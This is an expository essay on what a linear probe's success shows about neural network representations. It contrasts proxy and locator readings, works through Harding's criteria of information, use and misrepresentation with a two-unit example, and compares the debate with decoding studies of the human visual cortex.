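# What a linear probe's success shows: a stand-in for the network's own decoder, or a way to locate information

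## What a linear probe is and the two readings of its success

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train to predict a property of a neural network's input from the network's internal activity. The property might be a word's part of speech or whether a film review is favourable. If the probe predicts the property correctly on inputs outside its training data, the internal activity contains information about that property that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers began training classifiers of this kind on language data around 2015. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image networks and called the classifiers "probes". The method is now among the most widely used in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

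A probe's success can be read in two ways. The probe may extract the property in much the same way as the rest of the network does, in which case researchers can study the probe in place of parts of the network that they cannot easily interpret. Or it may only have found a place where the property is easy to extract, whether or not anything else in the network extracts it there.

### Inside the network

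A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes on a new list. This new list is the layer's activation for a given input, written h, and each number in it is the value of one unit. Training fixes the weights, but the activations change with every input. A probe uses these activations as its data.

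Most language models today are transformers, and a transformer has a separate activation at each layer for each position in the text (each word or piece of a word). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this activation as a running total to which each layer adds an update. Part of the update comes from a step called attention, which moves information between positions. So the activation for "love" can differ between "love is blind", where the word is the subject, and "greed can blind love", where it is the object.

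Any layer divides the network into an upstream system, which is everything that produces the layer's activation, and a downstream system, which is everything that uses the activation to produce the output. These terms follow Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), a philosophical paper on what it takes for part of a language model to represent something. In a transformer, the division is not quite clean for a single position, because later layers also draw on other positions, so information can reach the output without passing through the activation under study.

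Any function that recovers a property from activations is a decoder of that property. A probe is one such decoder. The network's own decoder is whatever the downstream system does to recover the same property on its way to an output. Researchers can inspect all of the network's weights, but as Harding points out, a complete description at that level reveals very little about how the system handles a property like part of speech. No single operation in the network is labeled "check whether this is a noun", which is why researchers use probes.

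### Training and testing a probe

To test whether the sixth layer of a language model carries information about part of speech, a researcher runs linguist-annotated sentences through the model and stores the sixth-layer activation h at each word, together with the word's correct tag. The probe is a separate classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into a probability for each tag. Training adjusts W and b until the probe puts high probability on the correct tags. The model stays fixed, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points.

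With only two possible labels, the probe has one weight per unit. It adds up the weighted values and compares the total with a threshold. The weights form a vector w in the space of activations, called the probe's direction.

The researcher scores the probe on inputs that were not used to train it, because even a simple linear probe can memorise its training examples. The first layers of Inception v3, one of the image networks in Alain and Bengio's paper, output a few million numbers per image, and a linear classifier with millions of weights can fit almost any labels on a modest training set, including random ones. Good performance on held-out inputs rules out plain memorisation. A property that passes this test is called decodable by the kind of probe used.

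Alain and Bengio, for example, trained linear probes at different depths of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. A probe on the input was wrong about 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 67% after the tenth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The decline was almost perfectly steady, although nothing in the training directly required the middle layers to make the classes linearly separable.

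### From loss to bits

Information theory gives probe performance a precise meaning. The entropy of a label Z, written H(Z), is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the activation:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A label that is equally likely to take either of two values has an entropy of exactly one bit. The conditional entropy H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

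I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Nobody can compute H(Z | h) directly for a real network, because nobody has the true probabilities. A probe gets around this. Its usual training loss, the cross-entropy, is the average of −log₂ q(z | h), where q(z | h) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, set out why this helps. The expected loss equals H(Z | h) plus a penalty for the distance between the probe's probabilities and the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and that penalty is never negative. So the loss is at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, and

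I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits typically assigns about 87% probability to the right answer. If the label is binary and both values are equally likely, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits of information about it. If one value occurs 90% of the time, the label's entropy is only 0.47 bits, and the bound falls to 0.27 bits for the same loss. For this reason, *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) divides its estimates by the label's entropy before comparing properties. Most software reports loss in natural-log units, which can be converted to bits by dividing by 0.693. The bound also has sampling error because the expected loss is estimated from a finite test set.

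A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in the activation. If the loss is poor, the bound is weak, and the activation could hold any amount of information. The information may be absent, or it may be present in a form this probe can't extract.

A layer computes its activation only from its input, so it cannot add information about the label. Pimentel and colleagues show that, if no two sentences ever produce the same activations, BERT (a widely studied language model from 2018) carries exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the raw sentence does. By that measure, performance rises through ResNet-50 because a linear classifier can extract the class more easily from later layers, not because those layers contain more information than the photograph. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a picture of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the same picture.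 The dump contains no less information, but only the picture would warn a person in time. A linear probe's loss therefore gives a lower bound on the amount of information about the label, and its success shows that the information is in an accessible format. Comparisons between layers depend almost entirely on that format.

### The proxy reading and the locator reading

Harding separates two jobs that researchers give to probes.

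On the proxy reading, the probe stands in for a way the rest of the network could decode a property, such as part of speech, from an activation. If this reading is right, the probe's direction and mistakes both matter, because the direction approximates what the rest of the network responds to, and the network should tend to make similar mistakes.

On the locator reading, the probe identifies the layer, position or region where the property is easy to extract. This depends on comparing the probe's performance at different places, as in the ResNet-50 figures, and its particular weights matter little.

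The two jobs often go together, as Harding says, but a probe can do one without the other. A researcher might use a very restricted linear probe to find the layers where a property is most accessible while believing that the downstream system decodes it nonlinearly. That probe would locate the property well but would be a poor proxy for the system's own decoder.

Both readings were in use long before anyone distinguished them. Alain and Bengio describe probing many layers as a way to ask whether information about some factor is "present in this part of the model", which is the locator reading. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, reports that some of the early language work assumed a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex one may pick up features it does not. That is the proxy reading, with linearity as the only evidence for it.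 *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, still includes both readings. It describes linear probes as a way to localise information and warns that complex probes may infer features foreign to the network. Current practice leans towards the locator reading. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) classes probing as a localisation tool, useful for shortlisting components that researchers then test by other means, and Barez and colleagues recommend it chiefly for generating hypotheses.

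The caution is justified because a probe is trained only on activations and labels, so deleting every later layer of the network would not change it. A result from Alain and Bengio illustrates this, though they use it for another purpose. They put probes into a small network for recognising handwritten digits before the network had any training, and the random early layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The later layers had learned nothing about digits, so the probes could hardly have resembled a learned decoder. The result still shows where the digits were easy to read off.

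To find out whether the network uses decodable information, meaning that its performance depends on it, researchers have to interfere with the network and watch the output. Ablation removes a component, or the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Steering adds a direction to an activation while the network runs. Activation patching copies an activation, or part of one, from a run on one input into a run on another input that differs in the property. For a probe with direction w, the usual ablation is a projection:

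h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

After this step the probe's weighted sum is zero for every input, so the probe can no longer tell the labels apart. Whether the downstream system also loses this ability depends on how closely its decoder matches the probe's. Reading a concept is different from changing it, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the two as separate versions of the claim that networks encode concepts as directions. The survey adds that any such claim is well defined only for a particular model, place in the model, definition of the concept and dataset.

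### Two units and three downstream systems

A small invented example shows how the two readings can differ. Let the label z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let n be noise, independent of z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The activation has two units. The first holds z + n, and the second holds n.

A linear probe with access to both units will learn to subtract unit two from unit one. This cancels the noise and leaves z, so the probe is right every time. The activation therefore carries the full bit of information about z. Unit one by itself carries about 0.49 bits. Unit two by itself carries none, because n is independent of z, yet the probe gives it a weight equal in magnitude to unit one's.

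Statisticians use the term suppressor for a variable like unit two, which improves a prediction without being predictive itself. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the general formula for this construction, under which a suppressor can get more weight than an informative unit. If unit two held the same noise at a tenth of the size, the probe would need to multiply it by ten to cancel the noise in unit one, so the uninformative unit would get ten times the weight of the informative one. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) described the problem earlier in brain imaging. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Blood pressure may be related to a disease that is unrelated to age. But normal blood pressure rises with age, so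 a good model will give weight to age to correct for that rise.

Three different downstream systems could use these same two units. The first answers with the sign of unit one, and the second with the sign of unit two. The third subtracts unit two from unit one, as the probe does. The probe is identical in all three cases. The table gives each system's accuracy before and after projection removes the probe's direction, which here is (1, −1). The last column gives the effect of steering, which adds that direction once to the original activation. Without steering, every system answers +1 half the time.

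| What the downstream system reads | Right, before projection | Right, after projection | Answers +1, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit one | 84% | 69% | 74% |
| Unit two | 50% | 69% | 16% |
| Unit one minus unit two | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The probe's total is always z, so the projection subtracts z/2 from unit one and adds z/2 to unit two, leaving both at n + z/2. In the projection column, the system that reads unit one therefore drops from 84% to 69%, because it has lost half its signal. The system that reads unit two climbs from chance to 69%, because the projection, which is meant to remove the label from the activation, has copied part of it into a unit that never had it. A fresh probe trained after the projection would also be right 69% of the time. The projection removes the label only for the system that matches the probe, which is left to guess.

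Steering fails in the same case. Adding the probe's direction should push answers towards +1, and it does so for the system that reads unit one. But the direction has a negative component on unit two, so it pushes the answers of the system that reads unit two towards −1.

The locator reading correctly implies that z is easy to extract from this pair of units, whichever system sits downstream. It would be wrong, though, to infer from the probe's weights that half of z is in unit two. Training a separate probe on each unit would correct that mistake (84% for one, chance for the other), but it would not show that the two units together determine z completely. The locator reading also doesn't tell us whether a system uses the information, since it applies equally to all three systems, including the one that reads unit two and ignores the available information.

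The proxy reading is exactly right for the system that subtracts, but false for the system that reads unit two, which has no decoder for z. It is only partly right for the system that reads unit one, which is probably the more realistic case. The probe correctly suggests that this system could get at z through a linear function with a positive weight on unit one. But the probe's direction is 45 degrees away from the one the system responds to, and the probe never makes the errors that the system makes on 16% of inputs.

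The mismatch also shows up when the data change. Suppose that on new inputs the two units have independent noise of the same size. Subtracting unit two now adds noise instead of canceling it, and the probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 76%. The downstream system that reads unit one stays at 84%.

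## Harding's account of representation and the two jobs of a probe

In the two-unit example, we could see what each downstream system read, so it was easy to say whether the probe matched it. In a real network, nobody knows how the rest of the network decodes an activation. Harding asks what a researcher would have to show, without knowing this, to say that the activation represents a property.

Harding's main example is a hypothetical case in which a copy of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation may be wrong, but nobody can check it without knowing what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, or to misrepresent it.

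### Three criteria

Harding uses "representation" as philosophers of cognitive science do, for an internal state that helps to explain what a system does. Machine-learning papers often use the word for any activation, which would make the researcher's claim nearly empty. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introduction to the topic for interpretability researchers, separates the vehicle of a representation from its content. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Harding's vehicle is a pattern of activations, h(D), which consists of the activations h(s) at one place in the network for every input s in a task D. A task is a set of inputs plus a measure of how good each output is.

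On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern bears information about Z.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent Z for some input.

The criteria draw on ideas that many philosophers share, and Harding illustrates them with varitel semantics, Nicholas Shea's theory of representation. According to Shea, a component represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation helps to explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. For example, certain cells in a frog's eye fire when a small dark thing passes, and the frog snaps at it. The firing correlates with both small dark things and food. Shea gives priority to the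 correlation with food, because the correlation with small dark things explains the frog's success only when combined with the fact that such things tend to be edible.

Harding includes the third criterion to explain how a representation can be wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey, illustrate the problem with a frog whose cells sometimes fire at bees. If the content of a state were simply whatever causes it, this state would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Theories like Shea's avoid this by appealing to what the state is supposed to detect, given its history. Harding wants to do the same for language models, since people often study them to explain the models' mistakes.

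### How much one activation carries

Harding says that a pattern of activations bears information about Z if someone can train a successful probe for Z, one whose average loss on held-out inputs is below some threshold. This relies on the bound from the previous section. She also argues that when a probe succeeds, the correlation between the activations and Z meets two further conditions that Shea sets for useful correlations. It must hold across some range of cases, which the task's inputs define, and it must hold for a single underlying reason, not by coincidence. Good predictions on new inputs are the usual sign of such a reason.

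A probe's success on new statements is not a very reliable sign that it tracks truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes that classified new statements of common facts as true or false with over 80% accuracy. On negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Harding could reply that a probe only ever shows information relative to a task D, and that negated sentences belong to a different task. That seems right, but then what a probe shows depends heavily on which inputs the researcher includes in D.

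The waltzes case raises a different problem, because it concerns a single activation. One fixed list of numbers has no alternatives, so its mutual information with anything is zero. The same is true of a single word in a code, which tells a reader nothing without the codebook. Harding therefore defines the information in one activation relative to a decoder g:

information in h relative to g = −H(g(h))

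Here H(g(h)) is the entropy of the probabilities that the decoder assigns to the labels. If a probe gives "waltzes" a 90% chance of being a verb and a 10% chance of being a noun, the score is −0.47 bits. An even split gives −1 bit, the lowest possible score with two labels, and complete certainty gives 0.

This measure does not depend on whether the decoder is right, so a confident "verb" scores as well as a confident "noun". That is unusual for a notion of information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. BERT's activation could not carry the information that "waltzes" is a verb here under Dretske's definition, whereas under Harding's it can carry plenty of information and still mislead the rest of the network.

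### The set of plausible proxies

Ideally, g would be the network's own decoder. If the downstream system consisted of a probe followed by some computation on the probe's predictions, a researcher could simply edit those predictions. But the network has no such separate step, and Harding doesn't expect any single probe to capture how it decodes a property. She uses a set of probes instead, the plausible proxies for the downstream system, which this section writes as G. She proposes two constraints on membership:

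- Linearity: a probe g belongs to G only if it has the form softmax(Wh).
- Size: a probe g belongs to G only if no strictly smaller probe of the same family in G is at least as successful.

For linear probes, size means the rank of W, the number of independent directions the probe reads. For probes that are small neural networks, it means the width of their hidden layers. The linearity constraint clearly makes sense if the downstream system is linear. For other systems, Harding appeals to evidence that networks often decode properties linearly. She calls both constraints defeasible.

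Both constraints only give reasons to exclude probes, never to include them, so an empty set would satisfy both. In practice, a researcher has to start with every successful probe and remove those that violate a constraint, which can leave many. For example, a linear probe for a property with two labels needs only one direction, so the researcher cannot use the size constraint to choose between different directions that all work.

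This happens in the two-unit example. A probe that reads only unit one has a loss of about 0.51 bits. If the threshold for success is 0.6 bits, this probe belongs to G along with the subtracting probe, since both are linear and have rank one.

### Ablate, control and modify

To test Use, a researcher changes the activation so that it carries less information about Z, and then checks whether the output gets worse. Harding writes the change as a function a, which takes one activation and returns another. It meets the ablate condition if

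H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every successful g in G

The ablate condition requires every plausible proxy to become less certain. The two-unit example shows why checking one proxy isn't enough. Take an input with z = +1 and n = −2, so that the units hold −1 and −2. Projecting out the subtracting probe's direction moves both to −1.5. The subtracting probe now gives each label 50%, as intended. But the probe that reads unit one becomes more certain, going from 88% to 95% on the wrong label, so the projection fails the condition, as it does on about 23% of inputs. If the network read unit one, a researcher who had checked only the subtracting probe would have misjudged what the intervention did. Harding is particularly worried about false negatives, in which an intervention leaves the output unchanged only because it missed the way the network reads the property.

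The change should also leave everything else in place. Harding imagines that BERT has to fill in the verb in "The man with the children ___ at us", and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher removes information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, and BERT's preference disappears. It looks as though BERT was using grammatical number. But the same change may have scrambled information about the sentence's structure, in which case BERT may have lost track of which noun was the subject. This can happen even if the two properties are statistically unrelated, because the same activations carry both. The control condition is meant to rule it out. For every other property Y, and every successful proxy f for Y,

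KL(f(h) ‖ f(a(h))) ≈ 0

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the proxies' predictions about Y must stay almost the same.

An intervention that meets both conditions is an ablate intervention. The network uses the information if an ablate intervention makes its output worse "in an expected way", a phrase that came out of peer review. Suppose a model predicts "is" with 99% probability and "are" with 1%. If it loses the information about grammatical number, the two should end up at about 50% each. If it moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may be worse, but this is no evidence that it had been using grammatical number. Harding takes unexpected damage as a sign that the intervention broke the control condition. The Use criterion as a whole excludes what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which earlier layers produced for their own computations and later layers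 never access.

For Misrepresentation, the researcher moves the activation towards a particular answer. If q is the intended distribution over labels, the modify condition is

KL(q ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(q ‖ g(h)) for every successful g in G

Harding calls the change a correct intervention when q is the true distribution and the control condition also holds. An activation misrepresents Z if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way.

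For "waltzes", the true distribution puts all its probability on "noun", so the divergence is −log₂ of the probability that the proxy gives to "noun". The condition therefore requires every proxy to give "noun" a higher probability than before. If a proxy goes from 10% to 60%, for example, the divergence falls from 3.3 bits to 0.7. The researcher then runs the rest of the network from the altered activation. If BERT now gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the explanation passes the test at that layer. If not, the researcher can try another layer or consider whether the proxies were wrong.

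Finding such an intervention is a separate problem. Activation patching might seem to be an easy solution: copy the activation from a similar sentence in which the word is clearly a noun. Harding objects that this assumes BERT represents the word correctly in the other sentence, and whether BERT represents nouns correctly is the very thing in question. She suggests adjusting the activation by gradient descent, in many small steps that reduce

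CE(p, g(a(h))) + λ · CE(f(h), f(a(h)))

Here CE is cross-entropy and p is the true distribution. The first term moves the proxy for Z towards the truth. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises any change in the prediction for another property Y. The researcher adds one such term for each property that should stay fixed.

### Proxies and locators

Activations preserve most of the information in the input, so a powerful enough probe can learn almost any labelling task from them. Researchers therefore limit the power of their probes and have written extensively about how to do it. Harding argues that this literature has been serving two purposes.

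One is to choose proxies for the downstream system, in which case a limit on the probe is a hypothesis about that system. Harding's example is a popular check in which researchers assign labels to words at random and train a probe on the result. A probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label, so researchers reject any type of probe that does well. In Harding's terms, they are removing members from G because they assume the downstream system could not be recovering the property by memorisation.

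That assumption could be false. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites evidence that deep image networks can often memorise very large sets of random data. Yetman argues that language models do more than memorise, at least sometimes, but a network could still rely partly on looking up familiar words to decode part of speech. If it does, excluding probes that can memorise would remove the better proxies.

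The other purpose of a probe is to help decide where to intervene. Training a probe at every layer is easy, but testing interventions at every layer, with controls for many other properties, takes much more work. A powerful probe gives little guidance because it succeeds almost everywhere. Researchers often find that a more restricted probe succeeds only in a run of intermediate layers. Harding suggests making representational claims about these layers, though she presents this as an intuition for experiments to test. For this purpose, a good restriction on the probe is one that reveals differences between layers.

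Harding separates the two jobs because a low-rank linear probe can pick out the right layer even if the network decodes the property nonlinearly. After choosing a layer, a researcher who suspects nonlinear decoding should add nonlinear probes to G for the intervention and check that the ablation lowers those probes' certainty too. A researcher who doesn't separate the jobs might use a linear probe for both and miss the network's real decoder, or use nonlinear probes for both and find that every layer looks equally good.

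| | Proxy reading | Locator reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to restrict the probe | The downstream system could plausibly decode in this way | Restricted probes bring out differences between places |
| Claims it supports | The network could decode the property much as the probe does, so moving the probe's predictions should move the output to match | The property is easier to extract here than elsewhere, so this is a good place to test interventions |
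| Evidence against it | Large changes in the probe's predictions leave the output alone; the network and the probe make unrelated mistakes | The probe does as well at other places, or with random labels; a different kind of probe favours different layers |
| What it leaves open | Whether the property is just as accessible somewhere else | Whether the network uses the property, and how |

Evidence against the proxy reading is often ambiguous. If an intervention changes the probe's predictions but not the network's output, the network may decode the property differently, or it may not use the property at this layer. A different intervention on the same property at the same layer would change the output only in the first case. The locator reading holds in both cases, because the property is still easy to extract there.

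Neither reading is enough by itself to support a claim about representation in Harding's sense. Locating a property with a probe satisfies the Information criterion, but testing the other two criteria requires proxies and interventions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers a less demanding, purely informational theory, on which representing something is just carrying information about it. On that theory, a successful probe is already direct evidence of representation.

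### What belongs in the proxy set

Harding leaves open exactly what belongs in G, but linearity is certainly not the final criterion. Lee and colleagues point to earlier work in which linear probes missed structure that nonlinear probes recovered more naturally.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes a more principled restriction. Two networks can carry out the same computation with different internal coordinates, so a family of probes meant to reveal the network's structure should be stable under such changes of coordinates. Linear probes are stable in this sense under any invertible linear change A. If a probe computes w·h in the old coordinates, the probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw computes the same number from Ah. Probes that read a single unit are not, because a change of coordinates can spread that unit's value over many others. Stability is a good reason to prefer some families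 of probes, but it doesn't determine which members of a family resemble the network's decoder, since both probes in the two-unit example belong to the same stable family.

Attention causes another difficulty. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a relation between activations represents something only if the network has an operation that exploits that relation. Attention is such an operation, since it compares activations at different positions by taking their dot product (multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the results). A probe that takes one position at a time cannot make this comparison. Even a linear probe given both positions could not compute the dot product, because that requires multiplying one activation by the other. So if a network reads some property by comparing two words, Harding's linearity constraint excludes the right proxy.

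The conditions must also hold for all successful proxies, which nobody can check one by one. Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample, much as researchers use a few random splits of a dataset to estimate how a model would do on others. Training more probes takes little compute, because the activations only have to be computed once. But the probes may make a poor sample. In the two-unit example, a linear probe will learn to subtract however many times it is retrained, because subtracting gives the lowest loss, so the sample would never include the probe that reads only unit one. Harding also suggests setting randomly chosen units to zero while the probe trains. This should work better, because the probe has to rely on unit one whenever unit two is set to zero.

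### Other properties and indeterminate content

The control condition covers every property other than Z, and no researcher can train a probe for every property. Harding replies that any attempt to draw conclusions from interventions has this problem. Researchers can control for the properties that appear in plausible rival explanations. They can err on the side of including too many, since probes are easy to train and an unnecessary control does no harm. For properties that nobody has thought of, she recommends choosing the smallest change to the activation that has the intended effect.

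She also considers whether it is possible to change one property and leave the others alone. Linear probes for different properties are bound to overlap once there are more properties than units, which is one of her criticisms of methods that project a probe's directions out entirely. She answers that any rise in uncertainty satisfies the ablate condition, so a small change may be enough. To judge how much disturbance to tolerate, researchers can compare the disturbance with the effect of random changes of the same size.

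The problem with this reply is that an ablation can be too small to show use. In the two-unit example, shrinking both units by 1% makes every linear proxy slightly less certain and hardly affects any other property. It also changes none of the answers, because all three downstream systems answer with the sign of a number, which shrinking doesn't change. So the intervention is an ablation by Harding's definition, yet it would fail to show use even in the system whose decoder is exactly the probe. A null result can count against use only if the ablation removed most of the information, and ablations of that size are the most likely to disturb other properties. Harding says that greater damage to the output is stronger evidence, but her definition sets no minimum size for the ablation.

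Large interventions can also push activations outside the range the network normally produces. Harding worries about this especially for early layers, where a lot of computation separates the intervention from the output and backup mechanisms may hide its effect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* finds that common techniques often do move activations away from their natural distribution, though some of these shifts are harmless. Harding suggests looking at the next layer as well as the final output. Researchers can apply the network's output step to an intermediate layer to get a provisional prediction and see how the intervention changes it. The next layer then serves as the downstream system, so the set of proxies has to change too.

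Correlated properties are harder to deal with. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an activation represents that a noun is plural or that it ends in "s". Words like "children" and "bus" separate the two, and Harding recommends running the interventions on such cases where they exist. But some properties may be so closely linked in the training data that no intervention can change one without the other. She accepts that it may then be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activation represents. Shea's theory also allows some indeterminacy, after giving preference to the correlations that explain success most directly. Accepting some indeterminacy seems reasonable, because if the difference between two properties never affected the network's training or behaviour, it is hard to see what could make one of them the real content.

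### How philosophers have responded

Several philosophers have since taken up Harding's criteria, and Misrepresentation has drawn the most criticism. Herrmann and Levinstein, who ask when a language model has something like beliefs, find it redundant for their purposes because any state that marks statements as true or false could mark one wrongly.

Yetman objects to the underlying idea that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Someone who reads a good map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, and the map's accuracy is what makes the failure so reliable. A map that is wrong about everything except the highways will still serve a driver who never leaves them.

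The reversed map is also a problem for Harding's test of Use. Without the map, this person would probably do better at reaching their destination, so under the test they would wrongly count as not using it. Harding could avoid this by redefining the task so that a good output is one that follows the reversed reading, since her framework lets the researcher stipulate the task. But Yetman regards this dependence on a task as a weakness in a general theory. A map of Toronto helps to explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, and a representation should likewise explain behaviour across many tasks. Yetman's own conditions refer to robust behaviour related to the property rather than to a particular task, although Yetman accepts that Harding's version suits her practical aims.

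Herrmann and Levinstein go further and require what they call uniformity, meaning that the same way of decoding a belief should work whether the statement is about cities or numbers. If the direction for "true" reversed from one subject to another, that would count as two decoding schemes. They defend uniformity partly because it makes the representation useful to researchers, so a network could fail the test and still keep track of truth in some piecemeal way. Uniformity is a useful extra check for the proxy reading, since a probe that works on only one subject is unlikely to match a decoder that the network applies to all of them.

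Millière and Buckner adopt Harding's tests for information and use. But they argue that the tests can't establish that an activation can be correct or incorrect, which requires a theory of what the activation is supposed to track, usually one that refers to how training shaped it. In the waltzes case, the standard of correctness comes from linguists' labels. The correct intervention shows what happens when BERT's activation moves towards those labels, but presupposes that the activation ought to match them. Harding largely agrees, and describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete theory.

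She also compares her approach to the "representational pragmatism" of the philosopher Rosa Cao. Cao counts a state as a representation if researchers can repeatedly pick it out with some probe and manipulate it to get the effects that a representation of that kind should have. Yetman quotes Cao's condition that behaviour should change "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content", which resembles Harding's requirement that outputs change in an expected way. On this view, a probe can be good enough without copying the network's decoder, as long as it leads researchers to a state they can control.

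How well researchers can predict the effect of an edit depends on the property they change. In Herrmann and Levinstein's grammatical example, editing the activation for "People" from plural to singular should make the model predict "is" more often than "are". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict, and researchers would already need to know a good deal about what the model is trying to do to predict it. This is because a model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive would both do better with accurate beliefs, but would produce very different outputs from them.

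## Object categories and scenes in the human visual cortex

Neuroscientists have trained linear classifiers on human brain activity since the early 2000s, and they soon faced the same question about what a classifier's success shows. The question is harder for them in one respect, because they can rarely alter a person's brain activity the way a researcher can alter a network's activations. They have therefore looked for evidence, obtainable without intervening, that the brain uses the information a classifier finds.

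### From recordings to maps

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. It locates activity less precisely than fMRI but can track changes over a few milliseconds. With either method, each viewing of a picture produces a list of numbers, one per voxel or sensor, which researchers treat much as they treat an activation in a network.

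Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe an imaginary experiment in which people in a scanner look at two striped gratings tilted at different angles. The researcher picks a brain region, such as the primary visual cortex (V1), and treats each viewing as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. A linear classifier is trained, like a probe, to separate the points for the two gratings with a flat boundary. If its accuracy on held-out viewings is reliably above chance, the region's activity differs between the gratings.

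In a searchlight analysis, researchers train separate classifiers on the small cluster of voxels around each point in the brain and map their accuracy. With MEG, they train a separate classifier for each moment and plot accuracy over time.

These methods can pick up differences that older analyses missed by averaging over a whole region. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues showed that activity in the visual cortex distinguished faces from other things even when they left the "fusiform face area", which many researchers considered a specialised face module, out of the analysis. Such results seemed to show where the brain represents faces.

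But decoding also has purely practical uses. A decoder that controls a prosthetic limb only has to work, and nobody infers from its success that the brain decodes its own signals the same way. Hebart and Baker (2017) argue that decoding studies of brain function often mix the outlooks of these practical applications and the older analyses.

### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein call the inference behind these maps the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, researchers who can decode information from patterns of neural activity have strong evidence about what those patterns represent. The three philosophers found it, stated or implied, in prominent studies and reviews published between 2005 and 2014. One review defined a property as "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neurons' activity is enough to read it out.

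Few of these papers argue for the dictum, so the philosophers reconstruct the argument themselves:

1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart, the activity contains information about them.
2. If the activity represents the conditions, there must be some way to decode them from it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the brain can use.
4. A linear classifier is similar enough to the brain's own decoding to show that information is in such a format.
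5. So successful linear decoding is good evidence of representation.

The appeal to similarity is the proxy reading. It has some biological support, since a single neuron could in principle compute a weighted sum of its inputs and respond when the sum is high enough. It also explains why researchers don't apply the dictum to the eye. The retina's output contains all the visual information the brain receives, but no simple weighted sum of it will separate cats from dogs.

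Advocates of the dictum already rejected it for nonlinear classifiers, arguing that these can extract information the brain could not. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. A linear classifier exploits any difference between the conditions that a weighted sum can pick up, whether or not the brain uses it. A neuron could implement a linear classifier, but this doesn't mean any neuron implements the one that training found.

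Their best examples come from regions that neuroscientists already understand well. V1 certainly represents orientation, and classifiers can decode orientation from it, yet nobody is sure how. The columns of cells that code for orientation are too fine for voxels to resolve. The classifier may be using slight imbalances in how voxels sample the columns, a bias in the way V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the grating. Applying the dictum here leads to the correct conclusion that V1 represents orientation, but the classifier may not be using the activity of the columns that code for it.

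Decoding accuracy is misleading about which visual areas specialize in motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet in one fMRI study, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. The difference seems to come from a directional bias in the responses of early visual areas that V5/MT+ lacks.

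This example also counts against a weaker version of the dictum, limited to the regions where decoding works best. That version relies on the locator reading, which here is true only of the recordings. Motion is easier to extract from V1's voxels, but we can infer little from this about how easily other neurons could extract it from V1's cells. Poor decoding can mislead in the same way. In macaques, fMRI classifiers failed to identify individual faces from areas where single-cell recordings show that face identity is strongly represented.

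Some of this criticism doesn't apply to artificial networks. A probe on a network's layer receives the same numbers as the next layer, whereas no neuron takes a voxel's value as input. The motion result is therefore a weak reason to distrust a comparison between a network's layers. The point about greed still applies in full, as the two-unit example shows.

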